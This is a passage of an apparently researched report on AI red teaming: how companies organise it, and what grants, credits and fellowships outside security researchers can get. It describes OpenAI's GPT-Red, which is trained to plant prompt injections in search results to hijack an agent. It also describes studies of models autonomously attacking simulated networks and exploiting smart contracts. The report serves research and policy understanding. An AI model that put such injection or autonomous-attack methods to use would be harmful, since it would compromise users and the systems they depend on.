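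Outside evaluators who test a model through an API can't tell whether the company serves the same model to its customers. FlashProve, from November 2026, addresses this by producing a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply. A checker can verify a reply of about 1,000 tokens in 17 seconds. The team built it with two universities, EPFL and MIT, and the company StarkWare. It requires about 72 times the normal computation per chip, which is far too much for everyday use, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports. Evaluators could still use it for occasional checks if developers agreed to provide the proofs. The published tests used one of Meta's openly available models.

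### How other companies organise the work

Goldman found that the red teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were closer to technical security and research than Anthropic's was. OpenAI's red-team programme informs its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's scaling policy, and Google DeepMind runs its own safety evaluations. By her account, neither company gives its red team an explicit duty to publicise its findings, though OpenAI does publish system cards and descriptions of its methods. OpenAI also recruits individual outsiders more formally, through its Red Teaming Network, than Anthropic does through its mixture of contractors and collaborations.

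Goldman's comparison does not cover Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or xAI. Microsoft's AI Red Team mainly attacks products, so it is more like Google's product team than Anthropic's red team. Of the four, only xAI did not join the 2023 White House commitments, which left each company to decide who would do the testing and whom the testers would report to.

Several of these companies also have AI systems that search for software flaws. Google introduced an agent called Big Sleep in 2024, and Microsoft announced in April 2025 that its Security Copilot had helped find 20 flaws in open-source bootloaders, the programs that start a computer, according to SC Media. TechInformed also lists OpenAI's Aardvark, from late 2025, and internal agents at Amazon and Microsoft. These tools' results resemble the Frontier Red Team's recent work, but a company can run a good bug-finding tool without testing whether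 its next model would be dangerous if misused.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

In 2026 OpenAI automated much of the work of attacking its own safeguards. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to find prompt injections and jailbreaks. OpenAI wanted an attacker that would keep inventing new attacks, because human testers can supply only a limited number, and a model that learns to resist those may still fall for a new one.

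GPT-Red learned by attacking other models that were trained to resist it. In a typical round, the defending model does an ordinary job, such as searching the web, and GPT-Red is allowed to change one of the search results. It can try several drafts of its attack on the defender before submitting a final version. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does what the attack intended, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes its job. An attack earns nothing if it relies on changing something a real intruder could not have changed. As each side improves, the other has to find better methods. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of this type.

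On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, which differed from its training tasks, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than the human competitors had. It also broke every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, and used weaker versions to train each of its main models from GPT-5.2 onwards. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model so far against prompt injection, but say the problem is far from solved. A model trained against GPT-Red should do well against it, so attacks from people and systems it did not train against are a better test.

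GPT-Red replaces only part of a frontier red team. It attacks safeguards, and people still set its goals and the limits on what it may change. It wasn't built to work out whether a model could help a novice grow a virus, or to notice a kind of harm that nobody at OpenAI had thought of. Outside experts still have the most to add in those areas.

### Testing and advocacy in the same team

When Goldman wrote about the Frontier Red Team, it was in Anthropic's policy division under co-founder Jack Clark, while the other safety teams reported to technical leaders. Earlier that year, Heaton had described it as part of both the policy and research organisations. In a 2026 job advertisement, Anthropic still placed the team in policy and sought engineers who could turn findings into "compelling demonstrations" for policymakers and the public.

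Placing a red team in a policy division creates a conflict of interest. The division promotes the laws and reputation the company wants, and testers who work there may learn which findings are welcome. Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that a team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives, and that Anthropic's choice probably gave it influence in Washington. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, has accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using safety fears to get rules that would hurt competitors. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie".

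Anthropic has reason to want frightening results, which support its case for regulation and advertise a powerful model, but also reassuring ones, which let it release the model sooner. There is good evidence that the team's work serves commercial and political purposes, whatever its motives. Anthropic gave Axios the news of the 500 flaws to publish on the day Claude Opus 4.6 went on sale. Anthropic's web page for *Claude Security*, a product that scans customers' code, presents the team's research as its basis. Graham has also called on television for industry-wide safety standards, as Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* reports.

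Clark responds that he put the team there on purpose, because both the company and the public need evidence about the risks. He told Goldman that he expected the work to lead to a much larger market for AI, but that its main purpose was to learn about safety. According to Anthropic, the team joined two others in the new Anthropic Institute in March 2026, which Clark leads as Head of Public Benefit, while Sarah Heck took over a separate Public Policy organisation. The Decoder reports that the Institute started with around 30 people. The testers no longer share a department with the staff who argue for Anthropic's positions on laws and export controls, but they still work for Clark, and the Institute is hiring people to publicise its research.

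Outsiders can check some of the team's results, though not Clark's motives. Anthropic published the competitions in which Claude solved nothing, which a team concerned only with marketing might have left out. A maintainer who receives a bug report can reproduce the bug. Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding before it releases the details, so anyone can later confirm that the company has not altered them. The biology trials and private tests are much harder to verify. Clark told Goldman that certain tests were impossible to game because Anthropic had never published them, but outsiders therefore cannot judge whether those tests are any good. The conflict of interest matters most for these results, and the government testers are the main check on them.

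### What companies promise in writing

Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, told Goldman that the real test was whether Anthropic would put national security ahead of its business interests, and that the answer would depend on who was in charge. The ten-day delay counts slightly in the company's favour. A written commitment would depend less on who was in charge. In June 2024 Anthropic itself recommended that developers fund outside red teaming and tie the release of new models to red-team results, as Fortune (2024) reported.

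Few companies have made firm commitments of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, the category that includes open-ended red teaming. They tended to promise tests for harms they had already identified, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

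The policies are also vague about what happens after a test. Many use phrases such as "may consider" for steps like pausing development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure what companies have promised, so a developer that regularly invites outside testers without committing to it would get few points for it. But outside researchers can't rely on a practice the company hasn't committed to, because the company can stop it without breaking a promise.

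Promises have also started to matter legally. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish such policies and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own policy. It is still unclear what would count as a violation, and it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise merely to consider outside testing.

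## 2023 to 2026: grants and API credits by application

Security researchers can apply to AI companies for help without knowing anyone there. By late 2026, successful applicants could receive anything from $1,000 in API credits to a four-month fellowship with a weekly stipend and about $60,000 for computing. The companies choose the recipients, often without explaining their decisions. OpenAI funded fewer than 3 per cent of the cybersecurity proposals it had reviewed by March 2025.

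### OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program

OpenAI opened its $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2023, offering support in increments of $10,000 as API credits, money or equivalent support. It wanted defenders to benefit from AI before attackers did, and it wanted better ways to measure models' security skills. Suggested projects included tools that patch flaws automatically, set traps for intruders, or help developers move old code to languages that prevent common memory errors. OpenAI strongly preferred practical defensive tools and would not consider offensive projects.

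More than 600 people and groups had applied to OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program by June 2024. *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) describes eight recipients: five university groups, two companies and one individual. David Wagner's lab at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on defences against prompt injection. A Boston University group tried to make language models better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The individual, Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, produced free training materials for students, journalists and investigators.

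OpenAI's ban on offensive projects did not exclude all research on attacks. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used its grant to automate the decisions that a red team makes during an attack and to study how agents perform in capture-the-flag challenges, both of which involve breaking into systems. OpenAI apparently accepted research that simulates or measures attacks if the purpose was defensive, but its published rules don't explain where the limit lies. An applicant who wants to test whether a model can write exploits would benefit from explaining what defenders will learn from the result.

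OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025) reported that the company had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, a success rate of at most 2.8 per cent. If the original $1 million covered all 28, the average grant was at most about $36,000. Anyone could apply through an online form, which attracts many weak proposals, so a serious applicant's chances were probably better than the overall rate. Even so, they were too low to plan a doctoral project around getting one of these grants.

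OpenAI added five priorities at the same time: patching software, protecting private training data, detecting advanced intruders, connecting AI to existing security tools, and making agents harder to attack. It also introduced microgrants, which are API credits for trying out an idea quickly. They suit researchers who don't yet have the preliminary results needed for a larger proposal.

In February 2026, OpenAI committed $10 million to the programme, all in API credits. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) invites teams with "a proven track record" of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the first four recipients, all security firms. Socket and Semgrep work on the software supply chain, the outside code that a program depends on, while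 Calif and Trail of Bits combine AI models with human vulnerability researchers.

The change made sense because reports of flaws were already piling up, and credits would do more for defence if they went to a team that could deal with the results. Trail of Bits later worked with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, in which security researchers check what the models find before passing it to the volunteers who maintain open-source projects. In the first week, Trail of Bits engineers worked with 19 projects and found hundreds of genuine bugs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. But the new criteria favour people who have already succeeded, and a student with an original idea but no record of fixing vulnerabilities fitted the 2023 programme much better.

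Some recipients of credits also got access to models that refuse fewer requests. Socket's announcement, which the grant directory Granted AI reproduces, mentions such access through Trusted Access for Cyber alongside the grant.

In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion, a thousand times the original fund, to help defenders of essential services use Daybreak, its restricted security service. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) explains that the money is credit for OpenAI's products and that the company wants recipients to use it within six months. The offer is for water systems, electricity grids, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source projects. Because it funds defence, a university group that wants to study the models themselves would have trouble qualifying. OpenAI may also gain paying customers if these organisations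 come to depend on its tools.

### What grant recipients agree to

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) restrict a grant to the project that the company approved, so a laboratory that finishes early can't use the remaining credits for its next study unless OpenAI agrees. Recipients can't sell credits, exchange them for cash or transfer them to someone else, and they must pay any tax on the grant.

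Applicants must also disclose related research and any other funding for the project. They keep the intellectual property in their proposal, but should not send anything confidential, because the programme is for work that the public can use. OpenAI warns on the application form that it may already be working on the same idea, may fund someone else to do it, and owes the applicant no exclusivity. A researcher with an unpublished method therefore has to describe it well enough to win a grant without revealing anything they would mind OpenAI using.

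In return for its support, OpenAI may use the recipient's name, project title and a short description in its promotional material. Recipients need permission to use OpenAI's name or logo, except to say that they won a grant. The company can end the arrangement if a project exposes it or anyone else to a risk of liability or harm. This clause is broad, and a project that embarrassed the company might come close to triggering it, depending on the reader.

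The terms give OpenAI no right to approve or delay a recipient's publications, which makes them much better for independent research than the non-disclosure agreements of its Red Teaming Network. OpenAI can still influence research by choosing which projects to support. It rejected more than 970 of the first thousand or so proposals, and outsiders cannot tell whether it was less willing to support those most likely to criticise its models.

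### A thousand dollars in credits

OpenAI and Anthropic also run programmes that give smaller amounts of credit to people who study AI. Anthropic has given selected researchers access since 2022, before Claude was on sale, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. Anthropic substantially revised its programme in July 2024, and OpenAI reopened its own to applications in February 2025 after making changes.

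| | OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program |
|---|---|---|
| Usual award | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year | $1,000 in API credits, with more in rare cases |
| Topics | Responsible deployment, misuse, and effects on society | AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority |
| Applicants | Researchers at academic or other research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | Researchers on those topics, with no stated need for an institution |
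| Decisions | Every three months | First Monday of each month |
| Models | Publicly available models only | Standard public models only |

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. OpenAI's list of topics is wider and includes economics, interface design and misuse. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* specifically invites proposals for new approaches to red teaming. Security researchers can therefore apply to both programmes, but they have to present their work as a study of AI risk. A proposal to use a model to analyse old network logs would probably do better as an application for a cybersecurity grant.

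At the illustrative prices used earlier, a question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs about one cent, so the $1,000 in credits would pay for about 95,000 of them, plenty for a study of how a model responds to different wordings of a dangerous request. But the same money would buy only 31 of the 100-step agent runs from the earlier example, about 2 per cent of what the imaginary study needed. TechRadar's *Anthropic is offering startups a free year of Claude Team* reports that Anthropic also gives $1,000 in credits to every start-up it approves for a separate programme, so the amount evidently reflects a standard promotional offer more than the cost of research.

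Credits also cost the developer less than their face value if it makes a profit on the tokens it sells. The cap probably has more to do with the number of applicants. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month, and sometimes thousands in one week, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). It reviews applications monthly and doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants.

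OpenAI does tell applicants the result, but takes longer. Someone who applies in early April has to wait for the June review, and successful applicants receive their credits around four to six weeks after it ends. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* rules out extensions, so recipients who need more credits must submit a new application that describes their progress. They also can't take the credits to another university. They can ask for higher rate limits, though those on the free tier must register a payment card first.

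Neither programme includes unreleased models. Anthropic reserves its own for a very small number of partners who test models before release. Its credits also don't cover fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. In special cases, Anthropic lets researchers use models it has withdrawn from general sale, which helps those who need to repeat an earlier experiment. They apply through a separate form and pay normal prices.

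OpenAI encourages research on misuse but still applies its usage policies to researchers who receive credits, and those whose accounts it suspends have to appeal. Anthropic warns recipients that it will take its usual action against accounts that break its policy too often. For jailbreaking, it recommends its Model Safety Bug Bounty Program, which pays people who find ways around its safeguards.

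### Funding with a mentor

The Anthropic Fellows Program provides much more money and regular advice from Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic planned it as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would spend six months on safety research, starting in March 2025. By autumn 2026, more than 200 fellows had taken part, and the usual fellowship lasted four months.

Fellows in the May and July 2026 cohorts could expect a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the United States, £2,310 in Britain or C$4,300 in Canada. Anthropic also budgeted about $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing. Over four months, a fellow in the United States would receive roughly $65,000 in stipend and $60,000 in computing, more than enough for the hypothetical study.

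Anthropic ran a separate security track for these cohorts. Possible mentors included Nicholas Carlini, Keane Lucas and Newton Cheng. Some past projects appeared on the Frontier Red Team's blog. Applicants needed fluent Python and a strong technical background, and experience in authorised attacks on systems was an advantage. Selection began with an application and references, followed by technical tests, interviews and a discussion of research. Constellation, an outside organisation that runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, managed the applications and interviews.

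Mentors suggest projects, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with a mentor. The work therefore follows Anthropic's priorities, even if fellows have a lot of freedom in how they do it. Fellows mainly use public APIs and openly available models, so they don't usually get the access that Anthropic's own red team has. Using public APIs and models makes it easier for other researchers to check their results.

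Some of the security work would not have suited OpenAI's defensive grants well. Fellows built agents that found flaws worth $4.6 million in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The agents also found two unreported vulnerabilities. In an earlier project, a fellow developed a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. Anthropic says this method became a key part of the safeguards for its more dangerous models.

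Anthropic also uses the programme to recruit. More than 35 per cent of past fellows joined it full time, which implies over 70 people if the figure covers all 200. Over 65 per cent had published work from their fellowship. The posting for the mid-2026 cohorts gave higher figures, with over 80 per cent producing papers and over 40 per cent receiving job offers. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some people decline offers and some papers go unpublished, but the programme may have become a little less selective as it grew.

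A fellow who hopes to get a job at Anthropic has a reason to avoid annoying its staff, and may drop a project that makes the company look bad. Fellows usually aim to publish a paper, which gives some protection because other people can judge the work. Still, a fellowship is better suited to learning how to do this research than to auditing Anthropic independently.

OpenAI announced a similar scheme, the Safety Fellowship, in April 2026. It is scheduled to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, and its priorities include safety evaluation, the oversight of agents and serious misuse (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows receive a stipend, computing resources and mentorship. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that the announcement came hours after *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved two internal safety teams. The timing may have been a coincidence, since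 a fellowship takes more than a few hours to design, but outside fellows who stay for five months are a poor substitute for permanent teams.

Researchers who want a mentor from a lab without joining the lab's own programme can apply to MATS, a non-profit that runs research fellowships. Its ten-week programme in autumn 2026 had mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and independent groups such as Redwood Research. Fellows received $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. With a choice of mentors, fellows can more easily do a project that isn't one company's priority.

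### Larger programmes with other aims

The largest offers to academics are for people who use AI to study other subjects. In July 2026, OpenAI launched a programme to give 100,000 researchers a year of advanced ChatGPT access, roughly equivalent to a subscription that costs $200 a month. Each researcher gets about $2,400 of service at the normal price, more than twice the maximum in credits for someone studying AI's risks. The programme is part of a $250 million initiative that also supports universities and projects at the US Department of Energy, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026).

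Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which began in May 2025, gives API credits to scientists. At first it mostly supported biology. In *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), Anthropic extended it to other fields and added 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. By October the programme had supported hundreds of projects. *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) announced partnerships with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups.

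These programmes show what the companies will spend on research that promotes the usefulness of their products, but they do little for someone who wants to examine those products. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) points out that researchers who study AI have long asked instead for a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the data it learned from. OpenAI and Anthropic answer that keeping the weights private helps prevent misuse. The concern is reasonable, since anyone with the weights can try to remove the safeguards, but withholding them prevents outsiders from running some of the most informative tests.

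Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller developer, offered a partial alternative in August 2026, when it announced grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service, to support safety research on models with public weights. The lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) includes a proposal to train a model in defensive security skills, then measure how much it has improved at defence and at attack. If it improves just as much at attack, training a model only in defensive skills won't keep it safe.

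Fine-tuning can also help researchers tell a refusal from a lack of ability. They can train a model to stop refusing and then give it the same task again. If it now succeeds, and the new training didn't teach it the task, the safeguards had been hiding the ability. Researchers can't do this with Anthropic's free credits, and results from an open model may not apply to the newest versions of Claude or GPT, which are often the models people most want to know about.

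### What to put in an application

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* has the most detailed instructions. Applicants describe the project in one sentence, then explain the problem in up to 200 words and provide a full proposal of up to 3,000 words. The proposal must be plain text, without links or images. OpenAI also asks for dated milestones, links to relevant publications with an explanation of why each matters, and a statement of whether the applicant needs a full grant or only credits.

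An application should say who will do the work, where and when, which models they will use, whether they will create new data, and how other people will get the results. OpenAI prefers a small project that the team can do well to a large one with too few resources. It also invites data on where current models fail at security work, so a few failed runs with an explanation of what went wrong are likely to be more persuasive than a page on why cybersecurity matters.

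OpenAI asks for a budget that explains what the team could achieve with different amounts of money. At the illustrative price of $32 for a long agent run, an applicant might write:

- $960 pays for a pilot with 10 tasks, three attempts at each and one model.
- $16,000 pays for 50 tasks, ten attempts at each and one model.
- $48,000 pays for the same tasks and attempts with three models.

The pilot is too small to measure a success rate precisely, but it can reveal broken tasks and scoring errors before they become expensive. A $1,000 credit award would cover it, and a researcher could use the results as evidence in a larger application. OpenAI also allows people to revise and resubmit cybersecurity proposals.

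Applications to the smaller programmes require less information. OpenAI asks for the research question and how its products will help answer it, while Anthropic asks about the team and the topic. Reviewers have thousands of applications to read, so it makes sense to name the risk, the model and the experiment in the first few lines. Groups with several researchers should submit one application to Anthropic for a shared account and divide the credits themselves.

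### Who is left out

Both access programmes are open only to researchers in countries where the company offers its API. OpenAI's cybersecurity terms also exclude nationals of countries under a US embargo, wherever they live, so an Iranian citizen at a German university could not accept a grant. The Anthropic Fellows Program requires permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for it. Some of these limits come from sanctions law. Researchers in unsupported countries are left with openly available models or a collaborator abroad.

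OpenAI particularly welcomes early-career researchers and those with little money to its access programme. In 2024, it also began offering free ChatGPT business accounts through the Research and Education Network for Uganda. These accounts are useful for everyday security work, but they're a poor replacement for API credits in an experiment with thousands of automated runs.

People without an institutional affiliation have fewer choices. They can't apply to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, though OpenAI's cybersecurity programme funded an individual in its first year. Anthropic's access programme doesn't list an affiliation as a requirement, and its fellowships don't require a doctorate, previous publications or machine learning experience. Model restrictions can still limit what individuals can do. Anthropic lets those with a record of reporting vulnerabilities apply for looser limits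 on defensive work, but not on simulated attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

OpenAI won't fund offensive security, and Anthropic gives free credits only for safety questions it considers important enough. Anthropic advises everyone else to buy credits, which is reasonable for a cheap study but doesn't help with an expensive one. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption from the usage policy, but Anthropic doesn't offer this option to people who apply through the form.

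## 2024 to 2025: credits and design advice through personal collaboration

A researcher who knows someone at an AI company may get credits and advice without filling in a form. Public evidence of this support is scarce and comes mostly from the resulting papers, where researchers list their employers, thank their sponsors and occasionally mention who helped with a prompt. The most fully documented collaboration is between Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, which used simulated networks to test whether models could carry out a whole cyberattack.

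### Attacks on ten simulated networks

Brian Singer, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, led the study. Five of its six authors were at the university, and the sixth, Keane Lucas, worked at Anthropic. Lucas is an alumnus of CyLab, the university's security institute, according to HSToday's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show How AI Can Autonomously Hack Enterprise Networks*. The collaboration therefore probably grew out of an existing acquaintance. Carnegie Mellon University's press release *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Demonstrate That LLMs Can Autonomously Plan and Execute Real-World Cyberattacks* states that Anthropic "provided model credits and technical consultation".

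Most earlier tests of models' hacking skills were limited to a single machine, but real attacks can involve many. The attackers who stole data from the credit agency Equifax in 2017 broke into two web servers, found login details on one and used them to reach 48 databases. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could carry out such an attack by itself.

They first built ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. One reproduced the Equifax network from public reports, and another drew on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The rest had layouts common in business or earlier research. The model usually had to copy sensitive data out of the network, but on the pipeline network it had to gain access to critical equipment.

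In the unaided tests, a model received a goal and wrote commands for a computer connected to the network. It then saw the output and chose its next command. Anthropic reports that in an early round with six models, only Claude Sonnet 3.5 obtained anything without further help, and it obtained a single file on one network.

Singer and his colleagues later examined the logs of newer models to find out why they failed. In the models' best unaided set-up, 47 to 90 per cent of the commands were irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model and network. The models completed at most 30 per cent of the necessary steps. Failing to break into one machine could also prevent a model from discovering anything beyond it. Long runs made matters worse because the models had to keep all the output in context. In one run of 108 commands, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file names.

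In the researchers' toolkit, Incalmo, the model chooses broad actions, such as searching a machine for useful information, and conventional programs carry out the detailed steps. The toolkit also keeps a record of the network that the model can consult. Models using Incalmo completely succeeded on five of the ten networks and partly succeeded on four others.

A later version of the study extended the test to 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines, most of them generated by a program. It used Claude Sonnet 4 with and without the toolkit.

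| | Anthropic's early account | Singer and colleagues' later version |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 10 | 40 |
| Models | Six | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Networks with any success, without the toolkit | 1 | 3 |
| Networks with any success, with the toolkit | 9 | 37 |
| Networks where the model got everything, with the toolkit | 5 | 9 |

"Any success" is a generous measure because, in the later version, a model needed to get only one important file or machine in one of five attempts. Still, Claude Sonnet 4 with the toolkit succeeded in all five attempts on 28 of the 40 networks. It often left valuable data behind, sometimes because it stopped after taking one item.

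It's harder to say how much of this success is due to the models. When the researchers removed the high-level tasks and made the models choose from 19 smaller steps, all ten models failed on all ten original networks. On nine of those networks, small models with the toolkit did better than large ones without it. The toolkit's record of the network can also suggest routes for the next stage of an attack, so a simple program that followed those suggestions would have been a useful comparison. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind.

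The networks also had no active defenders, and every attack relied on known weaknesses. When the study covered only ten networks, CIO Dive reported Singer as saying it was unclear how well the toolkit would work on others. The 30 generated networks partly address this, but they too were undefended. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can plan an attack across many machines if suitable tools carry out the details, but much weaker evidence about what would happen on a real company's network.

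### Where the expert's advice entered

Singer and colleagues wrote the prompt for one of the unaided tests with "a domain expert at a leading LLM provider", which they don't name. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, given Lucas's role and the technical consultation, but the team also presented early work at a security workshop that OpenAI hosted.

In the May 2025 version, this prompt produced the only partial success among the unaided runs, when one model obtained 11 of 25 files on one network. The other prompts and systems yielded no files, which suggests that the expert's advice was valuable.

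A single result of this kind can't prove much. The researchers made five attempts with each model on each network, and a prompt that works 13 per cent of the time will fail five times in a row about half the time. A competing prompt with no successes might therefore have been almost as good. The 11 files also aren't independent successes, because each machine in the study's chain network, which has 25 sets of data, holds the login details for another. A model that has crossed one link can cross the next in the same way. The later logs support this explanation, since Claude Sonnet 4's simple methods of controlling machines were good enough for the chain but failed on the other networks.

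A company's expert might also write a prompt that suits the company's own model, which would distort a comparison between models even if the expert meant only to help. The later results are somewhat reassuring, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both partially succeeded with the expert's prompt, although Claude also obtained some data on the Equifax network, where Gemini got none.

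Any improvement from the prompt strengthened the baseline that the toolkit had to beat. Researchers can make a new tool look impressive by comparing it with a poor prompt, either deliberately or because they don't know how to write a better one. The expert's help made this less likely. It probably made the toolkit's advantage look a little smaller, whereas a sponsor with an interest in a dramatic result would want it to look larger.

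### What the study cost

The May 2025 version gives a price of $0.10 to $15 per attempt. The most a researcher would have to pay to test one model on the original networks is therefore

10 networks × 5 attempts × $15 = $750

At the lowest price, the same 50 attempts would cost $5. Most attempts were well below the maximum. With the toolkit, Claude Sonnet 4 used an average of about 269,000 input tokens and 7,200 output tokens per attempt. At the illustrative prices used earlier, that would cost about 91 cents per attempt, or roughly $46 for 50.

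This is much cheaper than the hypothetical $32 agent run. One reason is that the toolkit keeps a separate record of the network, so the researchers don't pay for the model to reread every discovery at every step. Each attempt could also last at most 75 minutes.

Singer and colleagues report spending about $3,000 in total on models from all companies, only three times the usual award from Anthropic's access programme. Anthropic's credits presumably paid for just the Claude runs. A university could probably have found the money elsewhere, but it would have had more trouble finding a co-author who worked at the developer and could advise on the tests.

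The total was low partly because the researchers limited their tests. Running nine attack systems with ten models on all 40 networks, five times each, would take 18,000 attempts. They calculated that this could cost $270,000 and take 937 days if the attempts ran one after another. So they compared many models on ten networks and used only Claude Sonnet 4 on all 40. More credits would have allowed a fuller comparison, but the researchers would also have had more logs to analyse by hand.

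### Fellows, a national laboratory and a security firm

Some collaborations start with an application and then depend on a mentor. The smart-contract study is one example. Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian carried it out through MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, the paid research scheme described earlier. Nicholas Carlini, one of the possible mentors on the programme's security track, worked on the study with them.

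They assembled 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, then tested whether AI agents could exploit them in a sandbox. They scored the agents by how much money their successful attacks would have taken. This is easier to understand than a percentage of puzzles solved, but it depends heavily on how much money each contract held, so one rich contract could outweigh many difficult ones.

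The $4.6 million total counts only contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. The data ended in June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and in March 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. This restriction lowers the total, but it means the models can't have memorised the attacks.

The two unreported flaws came from a second experiment, in which agents examined 2,849 new contracts. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions in simulated smart contract exploits* reports that GPT-5's simulated exploits earned $3,694 and that its API use cost about $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. The profit was small, at about $109 per flaw, but a slight fall in API token prices would increase it considerably.

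With $1,000 in credits, a researcher could have scanned about 820 of the contracts in the experiment, with roughly an even chance of finding at least one of the two flaws. Someone who found neither might have reported that the agent couldn't discover new flaws. A fellow's monthly computing budget would cover scanning every contract and leave money for mistakes.

Anthropic has also worked with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy. A partner of this size has its own staff and funding, so it probably needs expertise and access more than free tokens, while a small team may need only the tokens. Janjusevic, Baron Garcia and Kazerounian (2025) thank Anthropic for API costs in *Hiding in the AI Traffic*. Two of them worked at the security firm Vectra AI and the third at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

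### What acknowledgements can't show

Researchers have little reason to thank a company for help they never had, so an acknowledgement is reasonably good evidence that they received support, though it is poor evidence of how much. The acknowledgement by Janjusevic and colleagues shows that Anthropic helped with their costs, but not whether anyone there also suggested changes to the design.

Published papers sometimes omit who provided support. Singer and colleagues report spending $3,000 in credits but do not say who provided them. The university's press office credited Anthropic. A search of published papers' acknowledgements for sponsored studies would have missed this one, even though its second author was an Anthropic employee.

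Failed requests are even harder to trace, because a researcher whose email goes unanswered usually has no paper in which to mention it. Nobody outside the companies can calculate a success rate for personal collaboration, as they can for OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, or check whether people from well-known universities and former colleagues do better than others. Lucas's connection to Carnegie Mellon suggests that they might, but it is only one case.

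The same problem affects studies that researchers started but never published. If a company supports ten projects and researchers publish only the three with striking results, readers will see three successful collaborations and won't know whether the other seven failed for technical reasons, found nothing interesting or produced results that someone preferred to keep private.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) is a rare study that reports unsuccessful requests. The researchers asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no reply and left those models out. They did, however, have authorised access to one company's proprietary models, which they don't name while the paper is under review. Four of the nine authors worked at Google, which also supported the study financially.

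Researchers' contacts at labs can therefore determine which models a study covers, before anyone advises on its design. But contacts don't remove every obstacle. The Carnegie Mellon team had help from Anthropic but couldn't test OpenAI's newer reasoning models, because a safeguard in the public API blocked the attacks.

### How instructions change the result

The November 2026 study also bears on whether a sponsor's advice can influence what researchers find. It examined how much the wording of red-team instructions affects the number of successful attacks. Its lead author, Michael Feffer, made the "security theater" criticism of 2024.

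They began by reviewing 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people and 190 on automated attackers. The instructions differed in 13 ways, including their length, how precisely they named a risk, and whether they defined harm. Some told testers little more than to make the model behave badly, while others were hundreds of words long, with detailed rules and examples.

For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions, including those that Anthropic gave its crowdworkers in 2022. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) and named each risk at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. Another copy of the same model used each version to write 100 attacks, which it revised in response to the target's answers. The researchers tried the attacks on five models with public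 weights, for a total of 22,500, and kept 20,812 after discarding failed responses.

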